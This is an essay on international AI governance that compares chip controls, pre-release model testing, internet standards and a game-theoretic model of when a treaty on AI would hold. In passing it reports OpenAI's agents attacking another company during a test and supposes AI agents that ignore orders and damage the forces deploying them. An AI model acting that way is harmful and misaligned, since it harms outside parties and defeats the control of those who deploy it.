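Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to the controlled chemicals, because frontier training needs them in large numbers and few companies can make them. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. A group of countries that included the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could make it very difficult for outsiders to buy these chips.

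Supervising AI chips would take more than customs checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that manufacturers would build into each chip to report or restrict what the chip does. An international body would watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one chip in a thousand, the sampling would have a 63 percent chance of catching a cheat who slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Sampling would therefore help against a large secret data centre, but it would be unlikely to catch a single altered chip, which might be enough to steal a powerful model.

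The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring factories. Under the treaty, inspectors checked every truck leaving a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Unlike missiles, which were dangerous wherever they went, most AI chips do harmless work, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

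Under the ozone treaty's trade measure, a country outside the treaty could keep trading if it showed that it was observing the limits. The present American chip controls don't let China regain access to the best chips by accepting a limit on AI, because Washington aims to keep it behind. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stronger export controls would improve the American position if the United States ever sought an AI treaty with China. That is plausible, but the controls would encourage China to join only if Washington was prepared to relax them in return, which would mean giving up some of its lead.

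The threat of exclusion from the CFC trade became stronger as more countries joined the Montreal Protocol, whereas the threat of losing foreign chips weakens as China learns to make its own. Export controls also give China a reason to learn faster.

The other way to exclude is to deny access to markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose plan PYMNTS summarizes, have in mind countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, along with the EU. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar rule for the United States. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release. Later, a model from any country would have to pass the body's tests before it could be deployed in the American market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis did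 not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

A market rule can work without China's consent as long as companies want the customers. A company that earned $10 billion a year in the countries requiring a test would take the test if passing it cost $500 million. But if the rule obliged the company to stop developing its next model, which it expected to be worth $100 billion, it would leave the market instead. The threat of exclusion from a market therefore works well for enforcing rules on products, but it would do little to stop a race to develop AI. It also doesn't affect models that a government builds for its own use.

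The comparison between AI and the precedents is weakest on substitutes. Households could still keep food cold after switching to a new refrigerant. Fist and colleagues suggest a similar switch for AI, in which governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI if automated research passed a danger threshold. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) rejects the idea that anyone has to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can.

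Existing AI would satisfy many customers, such as a hospital that wants help with its records, but not a government that wants to be better at hacking than its rival. DuPont could expect to profit from a ban on CFCs by selling their replacements. AI companies could similarly profit from wider use of existing models, but those whose investors expect them to build something far more powerful would probably lose more than they gained.

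Paying poorer countries to join may carry over better to AI. China and India joined the ozone treaty after richer countries offered to pay their extra costs, and the talk on a superintelligence treaty describes access to nuclear power as compensation for states that gave up nuclear weapons. Countries without frontier developers could receive cheap access to tested models in return for enforcing the limits. They would give up little, so they might need little compensation, but the United States and China would be harder to compensate.

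### Aviation: testing models before release

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is now like cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He had previously supported laws that required companies only to disclose their safety practices, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have missed them.

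Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover four dangers:

- attacks on computer systems
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release, as a regulator can ground an aircraft. A government agency or private testers under government supervision could test the models, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

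This is ordinary regulation, except for automated research, whose dangers lie mostly in the future. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear material that people can turn into weapons than like aircraft, and threaten humanity rather than just public safety. Stricter measures might then be necessary. He therefore supports product rules without emergency framing for present models, but leaves open whether limiting later ones will require something closer to humanity securitization.

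Aircraft certification depends on several things that AI testing lacks, starting with a published standard. An aircraft maker knows the rules before it designs a wing, and engineers then bend the wing under one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. American AI developers had no such rules in 2026. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a review under which companies give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Officials ran the review for weeks without published criteria or deadlines. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, claims that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to get approval.

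Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for biological weapons could help someone build one. De Mooy points out that export rules have long specified the encryption key length that triggers a review while keeping the government's methods secret. A similar rule for AI could specify which models need testing without revealing the tests.

Certification also relies on the product staying the same. An aircraft maker needs approval to alter a certified design, but an AI model can gain new abilities when a user connects it to better tools. Testing is also riskier for AI: OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, whereas a wing that breaks in a test rig hurts nobody outside.

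The examiners must also be independent. Under the voluntary accord that American companies signed in September 2026, the companies choose their own auditors, who don't need a government licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* considers this an advantage because it avoids the usual faults of government licensing. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for caution, because the FAA had left much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

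Regulators could avoid part of the measurement problem by checking how a company works instead of scoring each finished model. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Foreign aviation inspectors do something similar when they assess a country's regulator rather than its aircraft. A rule of this kind could apply during training, before there is a finished model to restrict.

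Amodei's international plan, which drew the main criticism, is for a coalition of democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects that the dangers Amodei describes extend beyond the coalition's borders. A closed group can't see what happens in the laboratories of countries it excludes, and those countries have little reason to obey rules they didn't help write. Ryan notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends.

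Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification before the next major leap in AI, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks have a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. He concedes that verification is difficult, citing the American rejection of biological weapons inspections in 2001, but sees this as a reason to start early.

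Aviation's history partly supports Amodei. The Chicago Convention was in force for 23 years before the Soviet Union joined, and the most effective penalties came from American and European regulators acting on their own. A coalition could therefore begin with rules for products and let others join later. But aviation was open to any country that met the standards, while Amodei's coalition would deny chips to adversaries, so they would have a reason to see its safety rules as part of the contest. Ryan's criticism is strongest for frontier development, where an unsupervised laboratory in a country outside the group could undo everyone else's restraint. His own remedy has the same weakness as the 1946 atomic plan, since a body with power over the most dangerous systems needs the consent of the states that own them.

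### The internet: common formats and limits on capability

Engineers can solve some of AI's coordination problems the way they solved the internet's. For example, AI agents need a common way to connect to databases and other programs. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and its competitor OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Nobody had to invoke a threat to survival, because each company's product became more useful when it worked with the others.

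Agreeing on a common format for reporting AI incidents is partly a coordination problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that a shared definition of an AI incident would let countries combine their records. Defining an incident can be hard even within one jurisdiction. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the Act's definition of a serious incident suits finished AI systems better than the underlying models. The European Commission has had to stretch the definition to cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

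Once a format for reporting failures exists, every company benefits if the others report honestly, but each may prefer to keep its own failures quiet. Honest reporting is therefore a cooperation problem, like filtering forged addresses, and requires penalties for not reporting or protection for those who do. Aviation provides this protection by holding inquiries that don't assign blame.

The history of internet standards does not show that states would comply with limits on AI capability. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would commit states to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building artificial superintelligence, and cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a weapon before it exists. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, describes a conditional version, in which AI development would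 pause once public safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. A country that secretly broke either agreement might gain a great deal. A network that abandoned the common internet protocols lost its connections, but a laboratory that ignored a limit on AI would lose nothing until someone noticed.

Safety research that rivals can share falls between common formats and capability limits. Bucknall and colleagues assess each area by whether joint work would make AI in general more dangerous, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They find cooperation relatively easy on verification research, which develops ways to check claims such as how much computation a company used in training. They find the same for writing shared protocols, by which they mean codes of good practice rather than formats for exchanging data. Joint testing and shared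 infrastructure are harder, since testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, may expose military secrets.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear explosions. This made both countries safer, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs. Joint research on AI verification could help in the same way, though a dishonest partner might hide a flaw in the verification tools that let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. This research wouldn't limit what a state may build, but it could make compliance with a later limit easier to check.

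### When a limit would last

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when two powers would keep an agreement on AI. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. *U* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *w* is the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Losing the race counts as zero, as does catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

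*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

In an example from Aarne and Petrie, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement then holds if the first side to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance below that level, because the other side would respond before the cheater gained much of a lead.

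In the model, emergency framing can strengthen or weaken an agreement, depending on its type. Without any such framing, the agreement survives if a cheater's chance of winning is at most 74 percent. Humanity securitization raises the *d* that leaders believe in, and if *d* goes from 10 to 20 percent, that limit rises to 83 percent. National securitization raises *U*, and if winning comes to seem worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56 percent. A speech that had both effects would lower the limit to about 63 percent. Better detection helps without any speech, because it lowers *w*, the cheater's chance of winning.

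Aarne and Petrie mistakenly write that cheating is never worthwhile, however good the cheat's chances, once the risk of catastrophe, *d*, exceeds 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of winning relative to the agreement. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. The two thresholds are equal when *U* is 2, but when *U* is 4, the risk must exceed 75 percent rather than 25 percent. Very ambitious states are therefore harder to restrain than the paper suggests.

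They also admit that leaders would probably rather be conquered than see AI destroy everyone. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the figure in their example would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

Getting a leading country to join an agreement may be harder than keeping it in. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if its rival offered a concession worth more than 0.08. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* similarly concludes that if a large lead in AI would last, the leader has no reason to accept even an agreement to declare big training runs in advance.

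That article also explains why detection may be slow. Inspections reassure, but they also create opportunities to spy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. AI makes the spying problem worse, because better tools for detecting a secret training run can also extract more secrets from a legitimate one.

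### What would move an entry

AI's military value could fall if armed forces found frontier models too unreliable to use. American officials gave up biological weapons partly because they thought germs were a poor weapon. If AI agents repeatedly ignored orders and damaged the forces that deployed them, each side might gain by holding back even if the other did not. A decisive success with AI in cyber warfare would raise its military value.

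Withholding chips would no longer exclude producers once China could make enough advanced ones itself, or once developers could train dangerous models with far fewer. The number of producers would rise at the same time. If each generation of models instead kept needing much larger data centres, both entries would favour a limit more. The entry on substitutes would also improve if existing AI gave companies most of the profit they expect from frontier models. A good sign of this would be developers moving staff and chips to safer work without being ordered or subsidised to do so.

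Measurement would improve if governments adopted a hazard scale and its ratings proved to predict real incidents. A slowdown in AI progress would give them more time to do this. Aarne and Petrie suggest another way to keep up with AI progress, which is to make the rules on a chip expire, perhaps after a month at first. The chip would then lock down until its owner installed an update signed by the responsible governments. However, Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand a veto over the updates, whereas two-thirds of the ozone treaty's members can tighten its limits.

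Scientists might agree more if several laboratories showed that a particular training method reliably produced models their makers could not control. Developers would then have a reason to avoid that method even if their rivals kept using it, and negotiators would have something specific to ban. Ozone researchers made a similar discovery on their 1987 flights into the Antarctic ozone hole.
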